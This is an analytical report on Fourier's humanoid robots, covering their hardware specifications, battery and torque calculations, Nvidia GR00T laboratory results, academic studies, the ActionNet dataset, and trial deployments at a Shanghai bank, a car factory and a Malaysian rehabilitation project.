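Each of the GR-2's actuators has two encoders, which are sensors that measure angles. In this kind of design, one encoder usually measures the motor's angle and the other measures the joint's angle after the gears. Gears have a little play, so the joint's angle can differ slightly from the one implied by the motor's position. The N1's specification sheet lists a maximum play of a sixth of a degree, which would move the end of a half-metre arm by about 1.5 millimetres.

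Fourier claims that the second encoder doubles the accuracy of control. That could be true of a single joint, but errors add up along the seven joints of an arm, and Fourier's sheets include no figure for how precisely the hand returns to the same point. In its *Overview*, the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics puts this figure at less than 0.05 millimetres either way for a comparable two-armed robot on wheels.

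In the standard GR-1 hand, two motors move the thumb, and each of the other four fingers has its own motor to curl it. The hand can close around a bottle, but it can't bend one fingertip separately or spread its fingers. The optional hand on the GR-2 and GR-3 has 12 degrees of freedom, so it can move more of its joints independently.

On the GR-2, this hand also has six touch sensors, each a grid of sensing points. If the robot picks up a paper cup, the pattern of pressure shows where the cup is touching the hand, and the total pressure shows how hard the hand is squeezing. The controller can then stop the fingers before they crush the cup. Fourier says the sensors can also identify an object's shape and material, but it gives no success rate.

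### Batteries

The GR-3 has two batteries, one of 702 watt-hours and one of 234. Its owner can replace them while the robot is on, presumably because one keeps it powered while the other is out. Fourier advertises this as running "around the clock". The batteries take about an hour and a half to charge and last about three hours, so two sets would keep a robot running continuously if somebody were there to swap them.

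Running the robot continuously would wear out its batteries quickly. Fourier rates them for at least 500 charge cycles. The robot would need about eight full charges a day, or four for each of its two battery sets, so each set would reach 500 cycles in about four months.

The advertised battery life also depends on how hard the robot works. The GR-3's batteries hold 936 watt-hours and its rated power is 936 watts, so it would run for an hour at that power. The GR-2 and the N1 would also last about an hour at their rated power. The GR-3's advertised three hours implies average use of about 310 watts, which may mean a lot of standing and talking. AgiBot, another Chinese maker, claims eight hours for its A3 Ultra, according to eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* (2026), but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the robot was doing.

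### Software for developers

The GR-2's software kit has ready-made modules for recognising objects, planning a path and controlling force, and it works with the simulators Isaac Lab and MuJoCo. A research team can train a program on many virtual copies of the robot, which falls can't damage, before trying it on the real one.

People can also teach the GR-2 by demonstration, either by controlling its arms remotely with a virtual-reality headset or by guiding an arm through the movement by hand. The robot records its motion and touch readings, which researchers can use to train an AI model.

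The standard GR-3 computer has no powerful AI processor. Fourier offers Nvidia's Jetson Orin or Jetson Thor as an optional upgrade, and the Max prototype also ran on a Jetson Thor, according to Lucia (2026) in *Why Meta Turned to China's Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot*. Running a large AI model on a GR-3 would probably require that upgrade or a connection to an outside server.

By July 2026, Fourier also had a system called FOCUS for controlling several robots at once. 金融界's *直击WAIC2026* (2026) describes how it divides up the work and makes robots give way to each other based on task priority.

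### The GR-3's covering and senses

The standard GR-3 has foam padding under Alcantara, a suede-like fabric. Fourier chose the materials and colours to make people feel at ease, according to *Fourier*, a company profile by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The foam should also soften a light bump, but it would do little to protect someone if the 71-kilogram robot fell on them. A friendly appearance could encourage people to stand closer than they should.

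The GR-3 locates a speaker from the slight differences in when the sound reaches its four microphones. It turns its head toward the voice, and its camera then finds the speaker's face and follows it. Software decides which sound, movement or touch to attend to first. Fixed rules produce quick reactions, such as a change of expression when somebody strokes the robot's head, while a slower large language model handles conversation.

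The GR-3 has 31 pressure sensors on its head and torso, which let it respond to a pat or a hug. They wouldn't register its forearm hitting somebody, so the robot would have to detect that from the resistance at its joints. Depth vision may be an optional extra. The brochure lists a camera that measures distance by projecting a pattern of light, but marks it as optional in one place, and the manual, Fourier's *Robot Overview*, lists only one ordinary camera. With one camera, it is harder to judge the distance to a cup or a person's hand.

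In its statement for the January 2026 CES show, Fourier (2026) said visitors could play chess against the GR-3, but Gasgoo reported that the game was tic-tac-toe, which is far easier for a robot to see and play. "Chess" may be a mistranslation, since the Chinese name for tic-tac-toe contains the general word for a board game.

### Why 50 kilograms and 3 kilograms measure different things

Fourier gives the GR-2's carrying capacity as 3 kilograms per arm. The GR-1's brochure and an earlier Fourier specification sheet list 3 kilograms per hand for the GR-1. When Fourier launched the GR-1, it said the robot could carry up to 50 kilograms, but that figure must describe a different kind of carrying.

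The difference comes from torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the joint. Suppose a robot holds 3 kilograms at the end of a horizontal arm 0.6 metres long, the reach that Rainbow Robotics gives for its robot. Gravity pulls on each kilogram with a force of about 9.8 newtons, so the torque at the shoulder is:

3 kg × 9.8 N/kg × 0.6 m ≈ 18 N·m

The shoulder also has to hold up the arm. If it weighs 5 kilograms and its centre of gravity is halfway along, the arm adds about 15 newton-metres, for a total of roughly 33.

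Holding 50 kilograms in the same position would take 294 newton-metres, not counting the arm's own weight, which is more than the 230 listed in the GR-1's brochure for its strongest joint. With two arms sharing the load, each shoulder would still need to produce 147 newton-metres. The GR-1's manual doesn't list a shoulder limit, but Fourier's *About GR-3* lists 74 newton-metres for the GR-3's.

The arms don't have to hold a load on the robot's back, because its weight passes through the body to the legs. If the robot stands on one leg with that knee 15 centimetres in front of the load, 50 kilograms adds about 74 newton-metres at the knee, which the GR-1 might manage. The launch reports don't explain how the robot carried the weight, but carrying it close to the body is the only way that makes sense. A nursing home couldn't tell from either figure whether the robot could pick up a 10-kilogram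 box from a table.

Peak torque is also a poor guide to sustained work. At its limit of 74 newton-metres, a GR-3 shoulder could in theory hold about 10 kilograms at the end of the arm in this example, but Fourier rates the arm for 3 kilograms. The rating is lower partly because the arm has to move the load as well as hold it still, and weaker joints further down the arm may also limit what it can carry. Heat is probably another reason, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, while the heat it produces rises with the square of the current. Going from 33 newton-metres to 74 would therefore produce about five times as much heat, and a motor that can produce the higher torque for a few seconds may overheat if it has to continue for minutes.

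Fourier's manuals and brochures give one load per arm, with no distance, duration or temperature. The launch reports for the GRW don't specify whether its 16 kilograms is for one arm or both. Boston Dynamics gives more detail for the arm of its four-legged robot, Spot. Its *Arm and gripper specifications* lists a maximum lift of 11 kilograms, a continuous lift of 5 kilograms at half a metre and a dragging capacity of 25 kilograms on carpet, all at 22°C.

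### What the specifications leave out

Fourier's manuals and brochures for its walking robots give durability figures only for the batteries. A specification sheet describes what a robot is built from and what it can do at its best, but it can't show how often the robot breaks down, because that takes records from many machines over many hours of use.

The closest thing to a reliability figure is the claim, reported by zhangxinyue, that the N1 completed more than 1,000 hours of outdoor trials, including slopes, 20-centimetre stairs and getting up after falls. The number of falls would be more useful, since the claim could be true whether the robot fell every ten hours or every ten minutes. It is also unclear how many robots shared the 1,000 hours.

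The GR-3's emergency stop cuts power to the actuators, according to its manual, so an operator who presses it could make the robot fall. The GR-1's brochure lists a "waist safety handle", presumably for steadying the robot by hand.

The specifications also don't show what a robot can do without an operator. Operators can control all three GR models remotely, and can control the GR-3's whole body. A GR-3 that pours a drink might be following its own program or copying a person in the next room, and its joint specifications would be the same either way. Popular Science's *This humanoid robot can cartwheel surprisingly well* describes a video of the N1 turning cartwheels. The cartwheels are good evidence of strong joints and fast balance control, but someone could have started them with the N1's gamepad, and a robot can repeat a rehearsed movement without understanding its surroundings.

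### Was the GR-1 the first mass-produced humanoid?

In its 2024 launch statement for the GR-2, Fourier called the GR-1 "the world's first mass-produced humanoid robot". That claim is wrong if "humanoid" includes small or wheeled robots. The Japanese company SoftBank began making Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, in 2014 and produced about 27,000. Nao, a walking humanoid 58 centimetres tall, had also sold in the thousands before Fourier launched the GR-1.

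The claim is more plausible for full-size humanoids that walk, but "mass-produced" is still a stretch. Oitzman reported at the end of December 2023 that Fourier had only just announced it was ready to launch the production version. By April 2025 it had delivered more than 100 GR-1s, according to TMTPost. If the total was close to 100, Fourier delivered six or seven a month, a rate more typical of small-batch manufacturing. Many of those robots may also have gone to customers who were still experimenting. The GR-1's 2025 design award entry, iF Design's *Fourier GR-1 Robot* (2025), describes its work in reception, hospitality and manufacturing as "experimental applications".

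Fourier's earlier wording was more careful. At the 2023 launch it called the robot "suitable for commercial mass production", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Fourier Intelligence Debuts General-Purpose Humanoid Robot at World AI Conference* (2023), and the manual calls it "mass-producible". Both phrases describe a design that a factory could make in large numbers. The GR-1 was probably one of the first full-size walking humanoids that an ordinary laboratory or company could order. That is an achievement for a firm that had been making hospital equipment, but a much smaller one than being first to mass production.

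## Laboratory experiments on Fourier's humanoids

Independent researchers have used the GR-1 since 2024, mostly using only its arms, at a table. In the best-documented tests, published in 2025 by the American chipmaker Nvidia, real GR-1s averaged a score of 77% on 13 tabletop tasks. An older control method scored 46% on the same tasks, so much of the result is due to Nvidia's software. Researchers have published far less evidence about the robot's legs, and almost none about how often it breaks down.

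In March 2024, Nvidia announced Project GR00T, its programme to develop AI models for humanoids, and named Fourier among nine robot makers for which it was building an AI platform. At its GTC conference, it showed GR00T on robots from Agility Robotics, Apptronik, Fourier and Unitree. Nvidia also used the announcement to promote a new computer for robots, so the nine companies were potential customers as well as partners. A year later, Nvidia tested its first open GR00T model on Fourier's GR-1 humanoid.

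### How GR00T N1 controls a GR-1

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes Nvidia's vision-language-action model of the same name, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Suppose the instruction is to put a red apple in a basket. A camera on the GR-1's head takes a picture. The software shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into 64 tokens, each a list of numbers describing part of the image. A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text from the internet, combines the tokens with the instruction. It then outputs numbers that represent what is on the table and what the robot has to do with it.

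A second network, the action module, takes those numbers and the current positions of the robot's joints and computes the next 16 joint commands at once. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. The vision-language model runs about 10 times a second, while the action module supplies 120 commands a second to keep the movement smooth.

The action module starts with random numbers in place of the 16 commands and corrects them in four steps. There is often more than one good way to do a task, and the random start lets the network settle on one. A simpler network that predicted a single best movement directly could average them instead. If half of the human demonstrators reached around the left of a bottle and half around the right, the average movement would go straight into it.

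It learns to make these corrections from recorded movements. Call the recorded commands A and the random numbers ε. During training, the software mixes them in a proportion τ, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement):

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network sees this mixture, the scene and the joint positions, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. When it controls the robot, there is no recording to copy. It starts from pure noise, predicts a direction V, moves a quarter of that distance and predicts again:

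A_(τ + 1/4) = A_τ + V/4

After four steps it has a usable set of commands. The paper gives the direction as ε − A, which would lead away from the right movement, but this is probably a misprint.

Fourier's hardware handles the last step of this process, in which the actuators move the joints to the commanded positions. The AI model probably ran on a separate computer, because Nvidia measured the model's speed on an L40, a server graphics card, and the GR-1's main processor is an ordinary Intel i7.

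### How Nvidia trained the model

Nvidia's operators recorded 88 hours of demonstrations by controlling a GR-1 remotely. Trackers followed the operator's wrists, and gloves tracked the fingers. Software converted these movements into joint angles for the robot 20 times a second, while the robot's head camera recorded its view.

That is very little data for a model of this kind, and each additional hour of robot movement takes a person an hour to record. Nvidia therefore used the recordings to train video generators, which produced 827 hours of artificial clips of the GR-1 doing other things. For example, a generator could start from one image and show the robot putting a spray bottle in a basket or in a bowl. Nvidia also turned a few dozen human demonstrations into 540,000 simulated ones. A program moved the objects around, adapted the robot's movements to fit, and kept only the successful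 attempts.

The rest of the training data came from other robots and from people, including nearly 2,000 hours from AgiBot's robots and about 2,500 hours of people cooking, assembling things and using tools, much of it filmed from their own point of view. Recordings of real GR-1s made up only about 1% of the nearly 8,400 total hours.

The human videos contained no motor commands, so Nvidia trained another network to compare two frames and produce a code for the movement between them. The same code could represent a right arm moving left whether the arm belonged to a person or a robot, which let the model learn from both.

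After this general training, Nvidia trained the model further on demonstrations of the tasks it would test. Operators spent between 15 minutes and three hours recording each task.

### Results on the real robot

Nvidia first tried the model on a GR-1 without this extra training. In one test, the object lay to the robot's left, so the robot had to pick it up with its left hand, pass it to its right and put it on a shelf. In the other, it had to put an unfamiliar object into an unfamiliar container. The model scored 11.5 out of 15 on the first test and 11 out of 15 on the second. It got half a point when the robot grasped the object correctly but failed to place it.

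The main experiment compared the further-trained model with Diffusion Policy, an established method that also turns noise into movements but learned only from the demonstrations of the test tasks. Nvidia trained each system twice, once on all the demonstrations and once on a tenth of them. These were the average scores on the real GR-1:

| Type of task | Diffusion Policy, all data | GR00T N1, all data | Diffusion Policy, 10% of data | GR00T N1, 10% of data |
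|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between containers (5 tasks) | 36.0% | 82.0% | 3.0% | 35.0% |
| Putting an object in a drawer, cabinet or chest and closing it (3 tasks) | 38.6% | 70.9% | 14.3% | 62.0% |
| Industrial tasks, such as pouring out a cup of screws (3 tasks) | 61.0% | 70.0% | 6.7% | 31.0% |
| Two robots working together (2 tasks) | 62.5% | 82.5% | 27.5% | 50.0% |
| Average | 46.4% | 76.8% | 10.2% | 42.6% |

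The robot had ten attempts at most tasks and earned partial credit for completing some of the steps, so a score of 77% can include attempts it did not finish. Packing machine parts was harder to test, and Nvidia made only five attempts. In each, the robot had 30 seconds to put five parts and tools in a bin. GR00T N1 packed 14 of the 25 items (56%), and Diffusion Policy packed 11 (44%).

With so few attempts, the results for single tasks are unreliable. A robot that succeeds eight times out of ten could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. GR00T N1's score on the cabinet task fell from 87% to 70% when it had ten times as much data, which is more likely to be chance than a real decline. However, a gap of 30 points across 13 tasks is too large to explain by chance.

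The extra training also made the model lose its ability to pass an apple from the left hand to the right, because all the new demonstrations used only the right hand.

### How much credit the robot deserves

Diffusion Policy often failed to start moving or misjudged its grasp. These were mostly software failures, since GR00T N1 did much better on the same type of robot. Both systems also learned the test tasks from the same demonstrations, so the difference in performance came from the software and its earlier training.

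The high scores are still good evidence that the robot's hardware works well. With all the data, GR00T N1 scored 100% on three of the five tasks that involved moving familiar objects. A robot with loose joints or a weak grip couldn't have done that. The hands were probably Fourier's own, since Nvidia's matching simulation uses them. It's harder to tell what caused the failures, because a hand can miss a lemon if the model gets the lemon's position wrong or if the arm doesn't move exactly as commanded.

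The tests also put little strain on the hardware. The robots handled objects such as fruit, cups and small tools, which probably weighed well under the arm's 3-kilogram limit. None of the tasks involved walking, and each attempt was short. Nvidia thanked Gu and five of his colleagues for hardware support and maintenance, so the robots had help that an ordinary customer might not get. A buyer would need to know how often those engineers had to repair the robots to judge their reliability.

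### Later versions of GR00T

Nvidia's next model, N1.5, got much better results from the GR-1. *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes a test in which the robot had to put one of two pieces of fruit on a plate, as named in the instruction. The older model went for the right fruit 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. N1.5 did so 93% of the time, and its overall success rate was 83%, up from 43%. Nvidia did not report the number of attempts, though most of the percentages would fit 30.

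N1.5 was much less successful with unfamiliar objects. It picked up and placed them 15% of the time, or 55% after training on videos of people handling them. The older model scored zero without that training.

Nvidia also used artificial videos to teach the robot actions that its operators had never demonstrated. N1.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts across 12 such actions, compared with 13% for N1. *DreamGen* (2025), the paper on this technique, reports that adding the artificial videos raised N1's average success rate from 11% to 43% across 14 new actions in a familiar setting. The success rate was 95% for watering flowers and 20% for ironing a shirt.

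Those were the last GR00T versions for which Nvidia reported tests on a real GR-1. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (2025), from that December, covers two-armed YAM robots, AgiBot's Genie-1 and Unitree's G1. When Nvidia (2026) released N1.7 in April, it listed the same three robots, and the GR-1 appeared only as a setting in some example code.

Nvidia gave no reason for the change. It may have wanted a robot that could walk and handle objects at the same time, since N1.6's new training data included recordings of the Unitree G1 doing both. Unitree will also supply Nvidia's official humanoid for researchers in late 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research*. Fourier has therefore lost the prominence it had in Nvidia's research in early 2025, although N1.6's training data still included recordings of the GR-1.

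### The simulated GR-1

Along with GR00T N1, Nvidia released 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated GR-1, which researchers call RoboCasa-GR1. In 18 of them, the robot moves an object from one place to another, such as from a tray to a pot. In the other six, it puts an object in a drawer, cabinet or microwave and closes it. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simulated robot as a GR-1 with Fourier hands. The tasks need only its upper body.

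Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. In August 2026, *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) reported 47.6% for GR00T N1.6 and 62.6% for the researchers' own model. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) reported 82.5% in September. In October, the model in *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) completed 1,016 of 1,200 attempts, or 84.7%. It put a cutting board's contents into a pan 98% of the time, but put a cup in a drawer and closed the drawer only 54% of the time.

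Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. The September paper gives 72.0% for an existing model called FastWAM, while the August paper gives 56.7%. In October, *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) reported 51.9% from its own run of FastWAM. Differences in training or testing can evidently change a score by 20 points. Comparisons within each paper are more useful, because the researchers could at least test every model in the same way.

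Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not be evidence about Fourier's hardware, because simulated motors don't overheat and simulated fingers don't wear out. A real GR-1 might do worse with the same software, and a person would have to put the objects back after each of the 1,200 attempts. The benchmark is still useful to Fourier because it gives researchers a reason to write software for the GR-1's arrangement of joints.

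Other 2026 papers use only simulated versions of the GR-1. In *Bridging the Morphology Gap*, the researchers fixed a simulated GR-1 torso in place and had it lift and stack cubes with a Fourier hand. For their physical tests, they used a Rokae arm and an Inspire Robots hand. *MiraBench* uses an Nvidia dataset of simulated GR-1 movements that began with ten human demonstrations.

Researchers have also found new uses for Nvidia's old recordings. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a world model, which predicts what happens when a robot makes a particular movement. In November, *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared a newer video model with DreamDojo on 100 clips of a real GR-1, each 4.8 seconds long. The newer model had learned from 3,000 recordings, and the test clips came from some of the same recording sessions. These experiments measured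 how well software could predict video of the robot, not how well it could control the robot.

Researchers have studied the GR-3 much less. It appears to be one of the 12 humanoids in *HumanoidPose* (2026), along with the N1, but that study is about estimating a robot's pose from a picture.

### Real robots with borrowed hands and disabled legs

University laboratories have also worked with physical GR-1s, often after modifying them. *OKAMI* (2024) describes a way to teach the robot a task from a single video of a person doing it. The software adapts the person's movements to the robot's body, then adjusts the arms' path to suit the objects' new positions. The researchers tried it on a GR-1 fitted with hands from Inspire Robots, using six tasks that included sprinkling salt, closing a laptop and packing a bag.

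*Generalizable Humanoid Manipulation with 3D Diffusion Policies* (2024) also used Inspire hands. Its method generates movements from noise, as GR00T N1 does, but its visual input comes from a lidar camera on the robot's head. The camera measures the distance to each point in view, which helps the robot judge how far to reach.

The researchers disabled the GR-1's legs to keep it stable and moved it around on a cart, whose height they could adjust for different tables. This was a sensible choice for a study of arms and hands. The researchers expected the method to work equally well on a standing robot once whole-body control had improved, but a standing robot also has to keep its balance whenever it swings an arm.

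Fourier's own hands had a bigger role in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program in a simulator, where dropped objects and collisions cause no damage, then transferred what it had learned to a real GR-1.

Transferring a skill in this way is difficult because a simulator never matches the real robot exactly. A real finger may have more friction than its simulated copy, or a joint may respond a little late. These errors matter most when the hand touches something. The Fourier hand adds a complication because only six of its 11 joints have their own motors. The other five move with those six, but their positions also depend on what the finger is pressing against.

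The researchers used Fourier's hands for most of the experiments and Inspire hands for some others, to show that the method did not depend on one design. They put one depth camera on the robot's head and another on a tripod in front of it. The tripod camera could see an object even when the robot's hand was in the way, an advantage the robot wouldn't have in most homes.

For a later study, *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), researchers fitted a GR-1 with hands from the American company Psyonic and split remote control of the upper body into simpler parts. Users could typically perform long, complex tasks smoothly after less than ten minutes of practice. This was mainly a success for the control system, but the robot's arms had to follow the operator closely enough for it to work. The researchers also used Robotera's Star-1 humanoid.

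Because the laboratories often used other companies' hands, these studies are weaker evidence for Fourier's complete robot. That doesn't necessarily mean Fourier's hands were poor. A laboratory might already own a pair of Inspire hands or have software for them. The studies are better evidence that the GR-1's arms are accurate enough for research and that outside programmers can control them directly.

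### Walking experiments

Fewer independent results exist for the legs. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (2024) describes a walking controller that accounts for the ground around the robot. The researchers developed it mainly on Unitree's H1, then used the same training process for a GR-1 and reported that the robot could cross various kinds of terrain.

The GR-1 was a useful test because its ankle motors are linked, so a controller can't treat them as separate joints, whereas the H1's ankle moves in only one direction. The training method deserves credit for working with both designs, but the result also suggests that the GR-1's legs can do more than walk on a flat exhibition floor. The demonstration doesn't show how far the robot could walk before falling.

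*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a single controller on humanoids from several companies, including the N1, a smaller Fourier robot. The N1's forward speed differed from the commanded speed by an average of 0.09 metres a second, compared with 0.05 for Unitree's G1 and 0.13 for Booster's K1. The N1 was better than the G1 at keeping its body at the right height, with an error of 1.5 centimetres compared with 6.7.

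All three robots had a perfect survival score of 100, which suggests that the test was easy or took place in a simulator, where many such studies measure their errors. The score is weak evidence that an N1 wouldn't fall over in a corridor.

Fourier helped fund *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), an ETH Zurich project on legged robots that copy movements in real time. The funding doesn't make the work wrong, but the project is less independent than a study by a laboratory that bought its robot.

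### The ActionNet dataset

Fourier has also published a dataset of its own recordings, ActionNet. It released the dataset in March 2025 with software for recording demonstrations and training robots, according to Qiao (2025), in *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Makes Humanoid Dataset Open Source*. Fourier says ActionNet has more than 30,000 recordings totaling about 140 hours, which is an average of about 17 seconds each. By comparison, Nvidia had 88 hours of real GR-1 recordings for GR00T N1.

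To make a recording, an operator wore an Apple Vision Pro headset that showed the view from the robot's camera. The robot copied the operator's arm and hand movements as it picked things up, poured or put one object inside another. Fourier used two versions of the GR-1 as well as the GR-2, with both its six-motor and 12-motor hands. All the tasks took place at a table, so a model can't learn to walk from the recordings.

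Each recording includes colour video, depth video and a file of joint positions. The file lists the positions the operator commanded and those the robot reached, so researchers can see how closely the robot followed the commands. Fourier's software converts the recordings to LeRobot, a common format for robot data. Nvidia uses an extended version of this format.

An AI model wrote a description of each recording from 26 frames of its video, and people then checked it. Fourier says the descriptions average 53 words, but the example in its documentation, about putting a lemon in a box, has nine.

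The dataset is less open than its publicity suggests. Downloading it requires sharing contact details, and its licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, bans commercial use. A university can train a model on the recordings for a paper, but a company would need Fourier's permission to use them for a product. Researchers who publish an adapted version have to use the same licence. The training software is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

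Fourier tested the data by training three existing methods on it, including the one from the 2024 study with a GR-1 on a cart. The company called their performance on its robots "impressive" and showed videos, but gave no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a robot learns better from these recordings than from another dataset.

It is also unclear how many outsiders have trained a robot with ActionNet. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, shows 230 downloads in a month, but some people who downloaded it may only have looked at the files. *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025), which despite its name is not about a Fourier robot, cites ActionNet and Fourier's six-motor hand. Nvidia did not list ActionNet among the training data for GR00T N1 or N1.5, and used its own GR-1 recordings instead.

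## Where the humanoids are used and how many Fourier says it has delivered

Fourier has shown its humanoids at trade fairs, and customers have tried them in a bank, a car factory and research laboratories. However, there is no well-documented site where one does regular paid work. In 2023 Fourier expected to deliver thousands of humanoids in 2024, but by April 2025 it had reported delivering only "more than 100" GR-1s.

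| Place | Date | Robot | Reported activity | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, Las Vegas | January 2026 | GR-3 | Dancing, talking, playing a board game | Demonstration |
| World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai | July 2026 | GR-3 | Fetching drinks in a mock home | Demonstration |
| World Robot Conference | August 2026 | Several GR-3s | Sharing out household jobs | Demonstration |
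| China Construction Bank, Shanghai | From July 2024 | GR-1 | Learning to receive customers | Trial |
| SAIC-GM car factory | No date given | GR-1 | Avoiding obstacles, assembling parts | Trial |
| PERKESO, Malaysia | 2026 | Humanoid, model not given | "Clinical validation" | Trial within a paid contract |
| University and company laboratories | Since 2023 | Mostly GR-1 | Experiments and recording data | Trial |

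### Dances and mock homes

At CES, visitors could talk to the GR-3, touch it and play a board game against it. It also danced at set times, which Fourier presented as a display of balance and whole-body movement. Like the N1's cartwheels, the dance is evidence that the robot balances well, but not that it understands its surroundings.

The demonstration in Shanghai that July was more ambitious. Fourier built a mock home on its stand, where a visitor could say "I'm thirsty" and the GR-3 would bring a drink. The robot has to work out that the person wants a drink, then find one and plan a route using a semantic map, which records where the walls are, what the objects are and what each area is for. 快科技 reported that the GR-3 did all this by itself, without anyone labelling the rooms or objects in advance, while a screen showed its plan.

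*Fourier Showcases 'Tech + Ecosystem' at WRC 2026* (Li, 2026) describes a similar display in August, called "Embodied Home" and themed "A Robot Butler's Day". Visitors gave instructions in ordinary language, and several GR-3s divided jobs such as home security, carrying things, keeping people company and greeting guests.

These displays are better evidence of useful skills than a dance, because the robots had to respond to visitors. But neither report gives a success rate or the number of times staff had to step in. Fourier's engineers could also practise for days in the same few rooms, whereas a real home has closed doors, pets and people who move things.

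Someone could also have been secretly operating the robots at the fairs by remote control. There is no sign of this, but a visitor couldn't have ruled it out by watching.

Gu said in an interview for National Business Daily's *傅利叶拿下马来西亚国家级康复项目* (2026) that Fourier would concentrate on hospitals first and move into communities and homes later. 快科技 was more optimistic, concluding that a single GR-3 could meet most of an ordinary family's daily needs, which is far more than a trade fair can show.

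### Training a bank's lobby manager

The best-documented trial is at China Construction Bank in Shanghai. In July 2024 the bank opened a base for training humanoids to work as lobby managers, the staff in Chinese bank branches who greet customers, find out what they need and send them to the right counter or machine.

Engineers taught the robots to answer questions, direct customers and explain how to use the bank's smart teller machines, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots trained at Shanghai's bank* (2024). China Daily did not name the robots' manufacturer, but Fourier lists the bank's training centre among its projects and says the GR-1 was learning to be a reception manager there.

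The bank then planned to use a humanoid to serve customers. In *金融科技创新应用声明书* (2025), a filing for a supervised trial of financial technology, it proposed starting at two branches on 1 December 2025. The robot would be on duty from nine to five on working days, greeting customers, answering questions, promoting the bank's app and handing out gifts.

The bank's filing is less clear about how much the robot would do with its hands. In the main part, the bank describes the robot taking a queue ticket for the customer. In the attached customer agreement, the robot only uses speech and gestures to help customers scan a code and get a number themselves. The second job is much easier because the robot doesn't have to grip a slip of paper.

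The bank also planned for the robot to pass difficult questions to a human lobby manager, and for signs and spoken notices to warn customers that its answers could be wrong. If the robot broke down and telephone support didn't help, an engineer would arrive within two hours and repair it within another two, so a serious fault could take it out of service for half its working day.

This plan does not show that the bank deployed Fourier's robots. The filing does not name the robot's manufacturer, and the bank stated that its head office and Shanghai branch would develop and run the service without a third party. The bank might have bought GR-1s and written its own software, or it might have switched to another company's robot. It does not seem to have announced that the service began.

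The GR-1's battery would also last for only about two hours of the nine-to-five day, so the bank would have to keep the robot plugged in, use several robots or choose another model.

During the documented period, the robots were in training under engineers' supervision. Neither Fourier nor the bank seems to have published how many hours they worked, how many real customers they helped or how often an engineer had to take over.

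### A car factory and a rehabilitation centre

Fourier also tested the GR-1 with SAIC-GM, General Motors' joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC. Fourier says the robot avoided obstacles, assembled high-voltage components and showed "rock-solid stability". It doesn't say how many parts the robot fitted in an hour or how many it got wrong. Fourier describes production work as a future role for the robot.

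The Malaysian case is harder to classify because it involves a commercial order, which National Business Daily puts in the range of ten million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). The buyer is PERKESO, the country's social security agency. Most of what the newspaper describes is rehabilitation equipment, namely a platform for training patients' movement and a set of RehabHub machines. Fourier added Kuala Lumpur's twin towers to the virtual training scenes so that patients could practise in familiar surroundings.

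The order also includes "clinical validation" of a humanoid, which normally means testing whether a device works and is safe with patients. The humanoid's part of the project is therefore a trial, even though the customer is paying for the whole package. National Business Daily does not give the number of humanoids, their tasks or their share of the price. It prints a photograph from Fourier of a GR-3 leading a patient through an exercise, but does not say where it was taken.

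The trial could still lead to sales. Gu said Fourier's relationship with PERKESO began in 2022 with a single product and progressed to joint research before the large order. In Yicai's *“第一批已经发货去法国”* (2026), a manager of Fourier's overseas rehabilitation business said the company takes the same approach where buyers are wary of rehabilitation robots, starting with clinical work at a local university or institute, and that some of these partnerships later bring in sales. If humanoids follow the same path, orders might take several years. Gu acknowledged that Fourier was still working out the business model for humanoids.

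### Laboratories and care homes

Researchers, including those at Nvidia, are probably the most regular users of Fourier's humanoids. The company had delivered small numbers of GR-1s to universities and AI firms by the summer of 2023. It lists ETH Zurich, the University of Texas at Austin and Tsinghua University as research partners.

These customers did use the robot, and some presumably paid for it, but the researchers were testing it or its software, and nobody depended on it to get a job done. A laboratory can also accept a robot that needs frequent repairs or has to stay on a cart, but a hotel or a nursing home could not.

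There is much less evidence from care homes, the GR-3's intended market. More than a year after the robot's launch, no named nursing home seems to use one every day.

The use of Fourier's rehabilitation robots is better documented than that of its humanoids. The Gaohang Community Rehabilitation Center in Shanghai has used the rehabilitation robots since 2022 and treated more than 4,600 people in that time, according to Datayuan's *傅利叶* (2026), a favourable profile of the company. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intelligent robots aid elderly rehabilitation in Shanghai* (2026) describes a patient there, a man in his sixties named Xu, who trained with an exoskeleton, an arm robot and a digital therapy system after a stroke. Within two months he could eat by himself and walk with a frame.

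One patient's recovery shows that the centre uses the robots in its ordinary work, but not how much they helped, since many people improve after a stroke anyway. The account includes the centre's name, a start date, a patient count and a description of what each machine does. No comparable account exists for a Fourier humanoid.

### Thousands planned, about a hundred reported

In August 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Fourier planned to start mass production by the end of the year and deliver thousands of humanoids in 2024. By April 2025, after the planned delivery period had ended, Fourier had delivered about 100 GR-1s. That was at most about a twentieth of the plan, if "thousands" meant at least 2,000.

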